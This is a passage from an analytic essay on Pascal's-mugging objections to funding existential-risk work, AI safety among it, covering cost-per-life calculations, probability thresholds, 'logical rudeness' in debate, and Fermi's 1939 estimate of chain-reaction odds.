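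The $12,500 figure is too low for two reasons. It assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone now alive, but Greaves and MacAskill's catastrophes include a dictator using AI to stay in power forever, which need not kill most people. Their estimate also covers a century, and many people alive today will die of other causes before it ends. If only half of the catastrophes were deadly, and half of today's population had already died when they struck, the cost would rise to $50,000 per life, still a small fraction of what American agencies spend.

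### Addressing governments

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should use this kind of argument in politics. They believe the case from astronomical stakes is too demanding for a democratic government. It depends on the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, which many voters reject. It also justifies extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, for example, would lose the support of most of its citizens.

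Cost-benefit analysis has neither problem. American regulators already use it, and because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay, it seldom asks them to pay much more than the benefit is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley's own calculation for the United States goes as follows:

1. They combine published estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a 17% risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. This is about 1.85% per decade.
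2. They propose a ten-year programme that includes AI safety research, better detection of new diseases and arms control. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
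5. About 79% of that benefit, or $510 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

The programme passes the test even if the lives of foreigners and future generations count for nothing.

Shulman and Thornley also think that longtermists would give up little by asking for no more than this. The most effective ways to reduce existential risk would already pass the test, and further measures would add less because their effects overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving the first chance with safer laboratories would lower the total to 0.5%. An early-warning system that halved the second chance would remove 0.5 percentage points on its own, but only 0.25 if the laboratories were already safer.

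Advocates who care mostly about the far future may feel that they are hiding their real reasons, but Shulman and Thornley want them to argue openly for longtermism, so that the public becomes willing to pay for projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. They think governments should fund these projects to the extent that citizens want them.

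### Doubts about the inputs

The weak point in these calculations is the estimated effect of the spending. Shulman and Thornley admit that they lack the space to defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points fully. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Imagining these worlds makes the figure easier to picture but provides no evidence for it.

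Their result depends heavily on that figure. At the $646 billion valuation, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points. If the true risk were a tenth of their estimate and the programme removed the same share of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion, below the $400 billion cost. They would reply that they chose pessimistic values throughout and that a reduction of 0.5 points is more reasonable, but they would need to defend that figure too.

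Greaves and MacAskill say that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. *Against longtermism*, a critical essay, quotes an earlier version of their paper in which the same one-in-100,000 figure is only a supposition. In the later version, they defend the figure by citing surveys in which experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 1% and 10%. The surveys support the first of their two inputs, the size of the risk, but don't measure the second, which is how much of that risk $1 billion would remove.

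Other estimates have the same gap. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates that preventing nuclear war would cost $1,250 per life saved. Its author knew of no estimate of the cost of reducing the risk of nuclear war, so used one for biological risks instead.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that a number can be unreasonable even when nobody has a watertight argument against it. They consider a pessimist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001% and thinks that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. They find this combination unreasonable but accept that the matter is contentious. By her estimates, the $1 billion has a one in ten billion chance of averting the catastrophe. It would save 0.8 living people in expectation, which no government would consider worth the money. Her cost per life saved is 100,000 times theirs, entirely because she uses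 different values for two numbers that nobody has measured.

We also have reason to expect guesses about small chances to be too high on average. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, points out that such guesses tend to be wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose the true chance is one in 100,000, and analysts are equally likely to get it right, overstate it tenfold or understate it tenfold. Their average estimate will be 3.7 in 100,000, because overstating the chance tenfold raises the average far more than understating it tenfold lowers it. But Russell also shows that one may need to raise an estimate that comes out surprisingly low, so the correction does not always favour the sceptic.

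An advocate who uses cost-benefit analysis therefore still has to provide evidence. But her listener can now say which input he doubts and work out how much the answer changes, and her case fails if the figure is low enough.

### Three probabilities

People who argue about whether a cause is a long shot often have different probabilities in mind, and in an election these can be far apart. According to Lewis, early work on the value of voting estimated the chance of casting the decisive vote as *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is likely to be. With 40 million voters and a *k* of 4, the chance is one in ten million.

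Suppose the worse party has a 50% chance of winning, and volunteers for the better party can bring out 400,000 extra supporters. If each extra vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of changing the result, the extra votes together have about a 4% chance of changing it.

| | Election | AI, on Greaves and MacAskill's lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| The bad outcome happens | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The whole project prevents it | 4% (400,000 extra votes) | 1 in 100,000 ($1 billion) |
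| One contribution prevents it | 1 in 10 million (one vote) | 1 in 10 billion ($10,000) |

If the better party would make each of the country's 60 million people £100 better off, its victory would be worth £6 billion. A vote with a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election is then worth £600 in expectation. That is worth an hour's walk to the polling station, at least for someone who cares about everyone in the country. But a voter who dismissed every chance below one in a million would have to stay at home.

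The $10,000 donation would save 0.8 living people in expectation, again at $12,500 per life. Dividing a project into smaller contributions lowers the chance that each one is decisive but leaves the cost per life the same, as long as each contribution has a proportional effect. The size of a contribution matters only to someone who thinks some probabilities are too small to act on.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that this could be a problem for individual donors. For society as a whole, their estimate is ten times Lewis's threshold, but they know of few everyday decisions that depend on one chance in ten billion. (They derive that figure from $10 billion of spending, apparently by mistake, since their own estimate is for $1 billion.) They are inclined to trust intuitions about what society should do more than intuitions about tiny probabilities.

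The three probabilities are easy to confuse, even in examples meant to clarify them. The one-in-a-million figure for driving is the risk of dying, and wearing a seat belt reduces that risk by only a third. Lewis's threshold is also for the risk of a disaster, but he praises pilots for a precaution that changes the risk by much less than the threshold. His examples therefore support acting on smaller differences than his threshold suggests.

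### Whole projects and single contributions

Yudkowsky's rule against multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts does not forbid small donations, because it applies to whole projects and not to each added dollar. As he clarifies at the end of *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, when enough people contribute to a large effort that either succeeds or fails, each contribution changes the probability of success only slightly.

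For Yudkowsky, an appeal is a Pascal's wager if the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability and someone uses the large payoff to shut down discussion of whether the next unit of effort should go there or to a different existential risk. A donor should therefore first ask how likely the whole route is to succeed. If it has a serious chance, she can compare the effects of giving to different projects without worrying that each effect is small.

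Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that an individual should look at the difference she herself would make. Thornley disagrees with the common argument that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, is high.

In his counterexample, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is one chance in "a bajillion" that he is telling the truth, and he reminds you that ten bajillion people are waiting for the result. When you complain that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. His reply gives you no reason to hand over the wallet.

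This refutes anyone who relies on the first of the three probabilities, but not Yudkowsky, who would also turn the stranger away, because the whole plan of paying him has almost no chance of working. Yudkowsky and Thornley disagree about tiny contributions to promising projects. Suppose a field of research has a 7% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a donation would raise that by one part in ten billion. Yudkowsky would say the donor isn't facing Pascal's wager, but on Thornley's test she may be, if one in ten billion is too small a chance to act on.

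Thornley thinks AI safety passes his test. The situation is still "up-in-the-air", he writes, and his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so their chance of averting catastrophe is "high, or at least high enough". He gives no figure except that it is far better than one in a bajillion, which is a very weak claim. If a message has to be passed on four times, with a 10% chance of success each time, it gets through one time in 10,000. At 1% each time, that falls to one in 100 million. The person it reaches must then prevent a catastrophe that nobody else would have prevented. A contribution can also do harm, as one reader pointed out, so its chance of causing a catastrophe counts against its chance of averting one.

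In the discussion under Thornley's post, one participant defended the people Thornley was criticising, saying that they usually discuss whether society or the American government should act, and assume that a government could greatly reduce the risk. Another participant agreed that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated for a government, but thought it far too doubtful for an individual choosing a career. An advocate speaking to a finance minister can therefore cite the chance that a national programme works, but one asking a student to change careers should also explain what one more researcher would add.

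### How to group contributions

Suppose a town of a million people will flood unless the residents build a wall that costs £10 million. Each £10 makes the wall slightly higher and lowers the chance of a flood by one in a million. If everyone gives £10, the town is safe. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100,000, nobody gives and the town floods, although each resident followed a rule that seemed sensible.

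A participant in the discussion of Thornley's post makes this argument with a version of the coin story in which many small sacrifices together change everyone's fate. The participant argues that a worry about Pascal's mugging must be wrong if it leads people to refuse each sacrifice and so leaves everyone in hell. The participant acknowledges that humanity assigning more people to a problem differs somewhat from one person deciding to work on it. A resident of the town can't make the others pay. Her own £10 still helps if every extra brick does some good, but if a half-built wall is useless, the value of her £10 depends on how many others are likely to give.

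Judging contributions together creates a different difficulty, because people can choose the group that suits them. Lewis estimates very roughly that crossing a road in Britain once without looking carries an injury risk of about eight in a million. Someone who did this daily for 80 years would have about a one-in-five chance of being hurt. People could therefore reject almost any precaution by dividing it into parts small enough to ignore. Lewis revised his threshold in response, so that worries about Pascal's mugging don't apply to a risk if it reaches one in a million on "at least one reasonable way to slice it".

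Dividing a donation has equally odd results. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, one dollar has a 10^-14 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and one cent has a 10^-16 chance. A donor who used Monton's threshold of 5 × 10^-16 would count a one-dollar gift but ignore each of a hundred one-cent gifts.

Lewis's revision leaves open which ways of slicing are reasonable. A commenter in another forum discussion suggested grouping together everything that humanity might spend on the problem. Spending $70 billion on existential risk over 20 years would fund ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant had a one-in-a-billion chance of success, their combined chance would be about 1%, and the commenter would still consider the money well spent if nothing better were available. At one in a trillion each, the combined chance would be one in 100,000, and the commenter would be much more sceptical. The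 commenter admitted that the choice of group was "pretty arbitrary".

Whether the contributions add up matters more than where the boundary falls. Votes add up. But if Pascal paid a million different muggers, the chance that at least one of them had magic powers would hardly rise, because nearly all of his doubt is about whether such powers exist. Work on AI could resemble either case. If researchers are solving many separate problems, adding more researchers will make success more likely. But if the main doubt is whether anyone can control a very advanced AI, hiring a thousand more may barely change the chance of success.

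Grouping also can't make a useless contribution useful. An organisation that prints leaflets nobody reads might call itself part of AI safety and quote a 7% chance that the field succeeds, but the chance would be 7% without the leaflets too. Asking Thornley's question about the difference a contribution makes would reveal this, while asking Yudkowsky's question about the whole route would not. But if people in the flooded town asked only Thornley's question and dismissed every small answer, the wall would not get built.

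## How these arguments end a debate

A resident who doubts that another £10 of bricks would protect the town can ask an engineer, and the answer may change his mind about paying. But if the stakes are large enough, no answer about the odds would matter. A reply that makes further evidence irrelevant or unwelcome is an argument-stopping move. Advocates make one when they say any chance is enough, and critics also make one when they dismiss a claim as Pascal's mugging because its stakes are high.

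### The threshold calculation

Suppose an advocate follows the expected-value rule and measures everything in lives. Her project has a probability *p* of saving *V* lives, and the same money could save *C* lives elsewhere. The project is worth funding if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/*V*.

If Bostrom's 10^52 future lives are at stake and acting would sacrifice one life, acting is worthwhile in expectation when its chance of success is above 10^-52. Suppose an advocate first claims a 1% chance, and a critic convinces her that this is ten billion times too high. She now puts the chance at 10^-12. In most debates, a correction that large would defeat her case, but 10^-12 is still 10^40 times the threshold, so she should go ahead as before.

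Now suppose that the stakes are the eight billion people alive today and the project costs about $40 million, which could save 10,000 lives if spent on malaria nets. The threshold is then 1.25 in a million. The same criticism lowers the expected benefit from 80 million lives to 0.008, so she should give up the project.

| Stakes | Cost | Threshold | Expected lives saved at 10^-2 | Expected lives saved at 10^-12 |
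|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^52 lives | 1 life | 10^-52 | 10^50 | 10^40 |
| 10^52 lives | 10,000 lives | 10^-48 | 10^50 | 10^40 |
| 8 billion lives | 1 life | 1.25 × 10^-10 | 80 million | 0.008 |
| 8 billion lives | 10,000 lives | 1.25 × 10^-6 | 80 million | 0.008 |

The criticism defeats both projects with stakes of eight billion and neither of the others, whichever cost one uses.

It is hard to imagine evidence that could bring an estimate down to 10^-52. Suppose researchers keep making independent findings that are each ten times likelier if the project is useless than if it would work. Four such findings would take an estimate of 1% below 1.25 in a million, but getting it below 10^-52 would take 51. The researchers might also share a mistake that makes all their findings worthless. If the chance of such a mistake is one in a million, and the project would then still have its original 1%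 chance of working, the estimate can never fall below about 10^-8, however many findings they publish. That is low enough to reject the project that would sacrifice 10,000 lives to save eight billion, but far too high to reject one with 10^52 lives at stake.

Debate stops when the probability needed to justify acting is far below every probability that the two sides could reach by arguing. For example, if an advocate claims a 10% chance of securing 10^52 lives, no study could lower that probability enough to change the conclusion. A small probability alone does not have this effect. A pilot's briefing may have only one chance in 100 million of preventing a crash, but a good study showing that briefings don't work would be a reason to drop them.

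The critic could still argue that the project is just as likely to do harm, or that nobody should follow the expected-value rule to such extremes. His evidence about the odds is irrelevant only to whether the advocate's project deserves any support at all. It would matter if she had to choose between two projects with the same stakes.

Once extinction enters a risk calculation, "almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable", according to *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 commentary on AI in Homeland Security News Wire. This is true with 10^52 lives at stake, but not if one counts only living people, because a 10^-12 chance of saving all of them saves less than one life in expectation. The commentary includes a better example of how to respond to high stakes. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion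 might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air lost it, and found that it could not.

A recent argument for mathematicians to work on AI safety can also be checked this way. Jacob Tsimerman announced in 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety, and he later set up an institute for it. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, by his fellow mathematician Gowers (2026), reports the argument that if mathematicians can reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they will save over eight million lives in expectation. (This means 0.1 percentage points. Removing a thousandth of a 1% risk would save only about 80,000.) If the work led to the loss of 10,000 lives, a critic could defeat the argument by showing that the true reduction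 was a thousand times smaller. Gowers was less worried than Tsimerman, but he joined the institute's advisory panel and decided that this was the time to think properly about the risk, treating the high stakes as a reason to look into the probability.

### Logical rudeness

In the thread where Karnofsky complained about Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky wrote that people who use Pascal's wager shut down a conversation about plausibility and so avoid "a logically polite duty to provide evidence and engage with counterarguments".

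The philosopher Peter Suber coined the phrase "logical rudeness" for responses that protect people from having to address a criticism. LessWrong's wiki page *Logical Rudeness* quotes him as writing that all such responses evade a responsibility to answer criticism on its merits, and that the theory being criticised permits the evasion. A conspiracy theorist does this when he treats every critic as part of the conspiracy. An advocate does the same when she believes that 10^52 lives are at stake and ignores objections to her estimate of the odds, because her theory implies that the objections don't matter.

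Suber adds that rudeness doesn't make a theory false, and that ignoring people because they are rude is also rude. So a listener who notices that an advocate can ignore every objection to her estimate still has to say what is wrong with her reasoning.

Yudkowsky broadened the term in a 2010 essay, also called *Logical Rudeness*, to cover other offences against "the cooperative exchange of arguments". One is switching back and forth between two reasons without conceding that either has failed. Another is quietly weakening a claim when someone challenges it. A third is giving a reason other than one's most important, because a critic who defeats it will have wasted their time.

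An advocate can easily do the last two at once. Suppose she says a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and a critic spends an hour explaining why that is too high. She replies that even one in a billion would be enough. She has weakened her claim by a factor of 100 million without admitting it. If one in a billion really is enough for her, the 10% was never her main reason, though she may well go back to it with her next listener.

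On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, Pascal similarly began by giving God's existence a probability of one half, then realised that his argument did not depend on that figure.

Yudkowsky's own example is of critics who attacked the Singularity Institute's mission as unnecessary or futile. When he pressed them, they said that its work still had a 10% chance of being necessary, which was enough to justify funding it. This argument favored his funding, but it frustrated him because he thought 10% was the wrong number and his critics had stopped discussing it.

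A few weeks later, in *Conversation Halters* (2010), he listed ten ways people try to cut off debate. The small-probability argument isn't on the list, but an advocate could easily combine it with some that are. She might say that nobody can ever know the odds, which he calls an appeal to permanent unknowability, or ask how anyone can be sure the danger isn't real, which is close to his appeal to humility.

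Yudkowsky accepts that people sometimes have good reasons to stop debating. The evidence may be overwhelming, they may run out of time, or supporters of a claim that was grossly improbable from the start may have failed to confirm it despite repeated opportunities. In such cases he wants people to state their reason "outright and plainly". One reader of the essay did this by saying, "Neither of us knows what we're talking about. Let's change the subject."

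An advocate who followed this advice would have to say, "Nothing you tell me about the odds will change my mind, because I think 10^52 lives are at stake." That sounds much worse than "even a small probability is worth addressing", but it is more useful to the critic, who can stop arguing about the odds and ask about the figure of 10^52 instead.

### Dismissing a claim because its stakes are high

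A year before those essays, Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, had described the opposite move. Over lunch, he had suggested that the laws of physics might turn out to allow humanity an infinite future, and that losing it would then outweigh every finite mistake. Someone asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. He had often heard the same question about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. He parodied the reasoning behind it in four steps:

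1. Cryonics has a large payoff.
2. Therefore, the argument works even if the probability is tiny.
3. Therefore, the probability is tiny.
4. Therefore, there is no point in thinking about it.

The third step is mistaken because a bet that would be worth taking at odds of one in a billion may in fact have odds of one in five. Yudkowsky thought Pascal's wager failed because of its tiny probability and the many-gods objection, and people who noticed only that an argument involved a large payoff assumed it had both faults.

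He had to defend the probability separately. He argued that cryonics could work if the brain stores memories the way neuroscientists now think it does, no catastrophe disturbs the organisations that keep the bodies, and technology keeps advancing towards its physical limits. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, the probability would be 12.5%. At 10% each, it would be one in 1,000. A critic could reasonably argue for one in 1,000 or much less, but would need to say which condition he doubted.

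Ozy Brennan makes the same complaint about AI in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. None of them said the chance was one in a sextillion (10^-21) but their work was worthwhile anyway because of the number of future people. Brennan compares acting on a 10% chance to looking for free ice cream at a library that gives it away one day a week, when you can't remember which day. Nobody would describe that as chasing an infinitesimal chance of an infinite reward.

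These answers show that the people who give them aren't relying on tiny probabilities, so a critic needs to explain why their estimates are wrong. But they don't show that the risk is anywhere near 10%. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, and the essay points out that people who look at the evidence and expect AI only to automate software engineering find other work.

A reader who replied to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* thought Brennan had misunderstood the critics. According to the reader, they mean the small probability that the future will contain septillions of people, which a high risk of extinction makes even smaller. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving a century but only one chance in 38,000 of surviving a millennium. The reader agreed that a 10% risk of extinction matters a great deal, and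 objected only to the claim that tiny reductions in it automatically take priority over everything else. Critics who say "that's Pascal's wager" should therefore specify which probability they mean.

Some critics don't discuss the probability at all. In September 2026 an engineer at the AI company Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* responds with a joke about a two-percent chance that blogs will bring the planets into alignment, and a comparison to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. The joke is fair in that anyone can attach a percentage to anything, but it is no reason to think the engineer made his up. The article's better point is that most people in the industry who make such predictions keep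 building AI, which is at least some evidence of how firmly they believe them.

### The dispute over insect pain

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued on LessWrong that if you think there is a 10% chance that insects feel intense pain, you should expect nearly all the intense pain in the world to be felt by insects. Many readers dismissed this as a Pascal's mugging. In *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, he answers that if people could ignore a 10% chance, Russian roulette would be fine as long as the gun had more than ten chambers. He would seriously reconsider dismissing any risk above about one in 10,000.

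He also points out that Pascal's mugger only claims that the enormous benefit exists, whereas we know that there are about 10^18 insects. The doubt is about whether insects feel pain, and he cites evidence on that, such as insects that thrash around and starve themselves to avoid eating capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot. He suspects that people use the label "Pascal's wager" selectively, for conclusions that would require them to change how they live. He has never heard anyone apply it to the claim that the war in Ukraine is bad partly because it could lead to nuclear war.

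His readers were wrong to treat 10% as a tiny probability, but they may have noticed that evidence about whether insects feel pain has little effect on how their expected pain compares with that of people. There are about 125 million insects for every person. Assuming that insects, if they feel pain at all, feel as much of it as people do, a critic who lowered the 10% to one in a million would still have to accept that insects account for about 99% of the two groups' expected pain. He would have to lower it to eight in a billion to bring their share down to half. Bentham's Bulldog partly avoids this problem by admitting that the label might be fair if someone were at least 99.99% certain that insects were not intensely conscious, so a critic who could justify that much certainty would have a good answer to him.

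### An exchange with both moves

On his blog Pluralistic (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow describes appearing at several events with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who insisted that because AI *might* do terrible things, it was wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow thought this was Pascal's wager applied to AI, but he didn't say so at the time. Doctorow says Bengio was very certain that the danger was real, so Bengio presumably had reasons well beyond the mere possibility of harm.

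Suppose Priya wants £2 million to study how to feed people after an enormous volcanic eruption. She tells Martin, who runs a foundation, that there is a 1% chance this century of an eruption causing a famine that kills nearly everyone. Martin says that people with stone tools survived eruptions on that scale, so he would put the chance at one in ten million. "Even at one in ten million," says Priya, "eight billion lives are at stake." Martin tells her that this is just Pascal's mugging, and the meeting ends.

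Priya's reply made Martin's point about stone tools irrelevant, and his reply made her evidence for the 1% unwelcome. She had also mistaken the expected loss of life for the number of lives her research would save. Suppose the foundation could save 500 lives by spending the £2 million on something else. At Martin's figure, a one-in-ten-million chance of losing eight billion people, the expected loss is 800 lives, so the grant would be the better choice if it prevented all of that loss. But if her research would prevent only one in 1,000 of these famines, it would save an expected 0.8 lives.

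Priya could instead have begun with the threshold, telling Martin to turn her down unless he thinks the chance of such a famine is above one in 16,000. She would then have to persuade him to raise his estimate more than 600-fold. She would admit that he is right about the people with stone tools and lower her own estimate to 0.1%. But she would point out that those people did not depend on farming, while eight billion people now rely on harvests that would fail if the sky stayed dark.

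Martin hadn't considered that, and agrees that one in ten million was too low. He still expects the cold to last only one summer, which people could survive on stored grain. Priya thinks it would last for years. Martin hasn't promised her any money, but they are arguing about volcanoes again, and they agree that ice cores from past eruptions would help settle how long the cold would last. She will withdraw her request if the cores show a single cold summer, and he will reconsider if they show ten.

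### When both sides accept a range

Suppose Martin had instead told Priya the chance was between one in 1,000 and one in 100, while she thought it was nearer 5%. She could then fairly say, "Even at your lowest figure, the project is worth the money." At one in 1,000, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, a benefit worth sixteen times its cost.

This sounds much like the reply that ended their first meeting, but now she is using a figure Martin believes and has correctly worked out what her project would add. They don't need to settle whether the chance is 1% or 5%, because he should fund the project either way. If he later learned something that lowered his estimate below one in 16,000, he could change his mind.

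Their agreement settles only whether to spend the £2 million. If the cost rose to £100 million and the research would still prevent only one famine in 1,000, the threshold would rise to about one in 320, which is within Martin's range, so they would have to argue about the odds. They might also want to know the right answer for its own sake, as Yudkowsky did when his critics offered him 10%.

Both people also have to really believe the range. A listener who says "fine, call it one in a billion" may only be trying to end the conversation politely. Brennan thinks people can reason fairly well about chances of one in 100 or even one in 10,000, but confuse themselves at around one in a billion. An advocate shouldn't rely much on a figure like that, even if her listener suggested it.

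Two people in a forum discussion of existential risk similarly concluded that "even if there's a 1% chance" is a poor argument on its own, but that it is entirely reasonable to act because one is fairly confident that the chance is *at least* 1%. One had complained that people who use the phrase without any other evidence give him no reason to believe that the chance is 1% and not 0.001%. The other replied that the exact numbers matter less than the reasons behind them, and that a critic has to answer those reasons. These were that people might well build superintelligent AI, that nobody is sure how to make its goals match ours, and that there seem to be practical ways to improve the odds.

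An advocate who says the chance is "at least 1%" has made a claim, and a critic who finds a mistake in her reasons can make her lower the figure. If she says only "even if the chance is 1%", she hasn't claimed that it is, so he has nothing to correct. The post under discussion added that the argument only had to work for probabilities such as 1% or 0.1%, and its author was much more sceptical of arguments that relied on 10^-10. A critic could therefore have defeated the argument by showing that the chance was one in a billion.

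## Down-to-earth reasoning about speculative causes

A cause is speculative when its importance depends on events nobody has observed. An advocate for such a cause who says that the chance is "at least 1%" has no past cases to count, and she would like the number to be high. Down-to-earth reasoning means judging the cause by what the evidence suggests at face value. The advocate doesn't make up for a minute chance by multiplying it by an enormous payoff, and neither she nor her critics use ingenious adjustments to get the estimate they want.

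Yudkowsky gave the fullest set of rules for down-to-earth reasoning about speculative causes in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, which starts from an argument between three physicists.

### Fermi's ten per cent

In early 1939, physicists had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. Leo Szilard saw that if each split released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. He wanted Enrico Fermi to take this seriously, but Fermi said "Nuts!" when their colleague Isidor Rabi raised it with him on Szilard's behalf.

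Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons, in which case someone could perhaps make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that a ten per cent chance of dying was not remote, and that he would be alarmed if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds.

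Rabi seems to win by accepting a low probability and pointing to the stakes. Yudkowsky, who took the story from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks the 10% estimate was the mistake. In his view, existing physics led one to expect a chain reaction, and Fermi had no physical reason to call it unlikely. He suspects that Fermi was playing the part of the skeptical senior scientist. If Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, Yudkowsky thinks, he would have said 1%, or one in 10,000 if he had expected Rabi to object to 1% as well. If Yudkowsky is right, Rabi's argument works only on people who don't anticipate it. He admits that his reading may be unkind to a man famous for his estimates.

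Several commenters defended Fermi, pointing out that his 10% was for the release of neutrons, and that he seemed to think a chain reaction quite possible if enough were released. The pieces of a split uranium nucleus have too many neutrons to be stable, but they can lose the surplus by turning neutrons into protons instead of emitting them. Free neutrons have no charge and leave no tracks, so nobody could observe them directly. Another commenter argued that if chain reactions happened easily, the Earth's uranium would have exploded long ago, so they could only be possible in a narrow range of conditions that people could create but that had not occurred naturally.

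Someone replied that engineers look for exactly such conditions, because any material that could explode by itself would already have done so, and the materials that remain need help to explode. But only three suitable kinds of nucleus are common on Earth, and only one, uranium-235, can sustain a chain reaction with slow neutrons. It makes up less than 1% of natural uranium.

Rhodes's history supports the commenters about what physicists knew. He quotes Herbert Anderson, Fermi's young laboratory partner, who wrote that nothing known then "guaranteed the emission of neutrons", so somebody had to observe and count them. Fermi had already proposed that experiment to Anderson, so his low estimate did not keep him from studying the question, though he thought talk of a weapon was premature. Szilard later recalled that both men had wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down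 the possibility and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

Yudkowsky therefore overstated his case when he wrote that there was no physical reason for such a low figure. But a question can be open without the answer being 90% likely to be no, and the surplus neutrons gave Fermi some reason to choose a higher figure. The later discovery that chain reactions were possible is only weak evidence that his estimate was too low. As one commenter noted, someone who gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on 1 has not made a mistake if it does. Yudkowsky also chose a case in which the remote possibility came true. Another commenter gave an example of one that did not, since physicists never produced an effective defence against nuclear missiles using beam weapons.

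Szilard borrowed money to rent some radium, and in March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons. The experiment was cheap enough to be worth doing whether the chance was 10% or 60%, so Szilard and Fermi could agree on what to do next without agreeing on the odds.

### Taking models at face value

Yudkowsky thinks Fermi could have done better by reasoning that, although nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, nobody was likely to have done so by then even if one was possible. Fermi could also have reasoned that if a chain reaction was impossible, there had to be some fact of physics that nobody yet knew.

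To put the first point into numbers, suppose Fermi began by thinking a chain reaction was 50% likely to be possible, and that if it was, there was a 99% chance nobody would have demonstrated one by 1939. If it was impossible, that chance was 100%. The lack of a demonstration should then have lowered his estimate only to 49.7%. An advocate can give the same answer to a critic who says her catastrophe has never happened. That is strong evidence only if the catastrophe would probably have happened by now were it possible. For example, if thousands of people have caught a new disease from animals and none has passed it on, that is good evidence that it can't spread between people. The lack of past injuries from a machine that hasn't been built yet is much weaker evidence that the machine is safe.

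The second point is less reliable. Yudkowsky applied it to molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom with tiny machines, which the engineer Eric Drexler had promoted. He argued that current physical models imply that it ought to work, and he wrote of "when it turns out to work", not if. Whether it will work is still unsettled, so the example is not evidence that the rule gives right answers. A commenter who had worked with nanotechnology objected that the machines would need an energy supply and would be too small and simple to act intelligently. These objections also come from physics, which suggests that people can disagree about what the models imply at face value.

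Even when the physics is right, it shows only that something is possible. The sun proves that nuclear fusion releases energy, but another commenter pointed out that commercial fusion power had been "30 years in the future" since the middle of the twentieth century. Someone replied that fusion was really about $80 billion away, because governments had never paid for the research. An advocate who wants people to prepare for a technology needs to estimate the chance that someone will build it in time for the preparations to matter, and she can't derive that from the laws of physics.

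She also has to ask how far to trust the model. *Dampening theoretical noise by arguing backwards*, an essay on risks that physicists derive from theory, gives a formula for this. If *P* is the risk when the argument is right, *Q* is the chance that it is right, and *R* is the risk one would have assumed without it, then:

risk = *P* × *Q* + *R* × (1 − *Q*)

Suppose a new theory implies a 50% chance that some experiment would be disastrous. If one such theory in 1,000 is correct, and the risk is otherwise one in a million, the overall risk is about 0.05%. If the same 50% came from textbook physics that is 95% likely to apply, the overall risk would be about 47.5%. *Dampening theoretical noise by arguing backwards* notes that the vast majority of theoretical physics papers never lead anywhere, so taking a new one at face value is a mistake. The theory behind chain reactions was much closer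 to textbook physics. Forecasts of how future AI will behave lie somewhere between the two, and an advocate ought to say where she thinks her own forecast lies.

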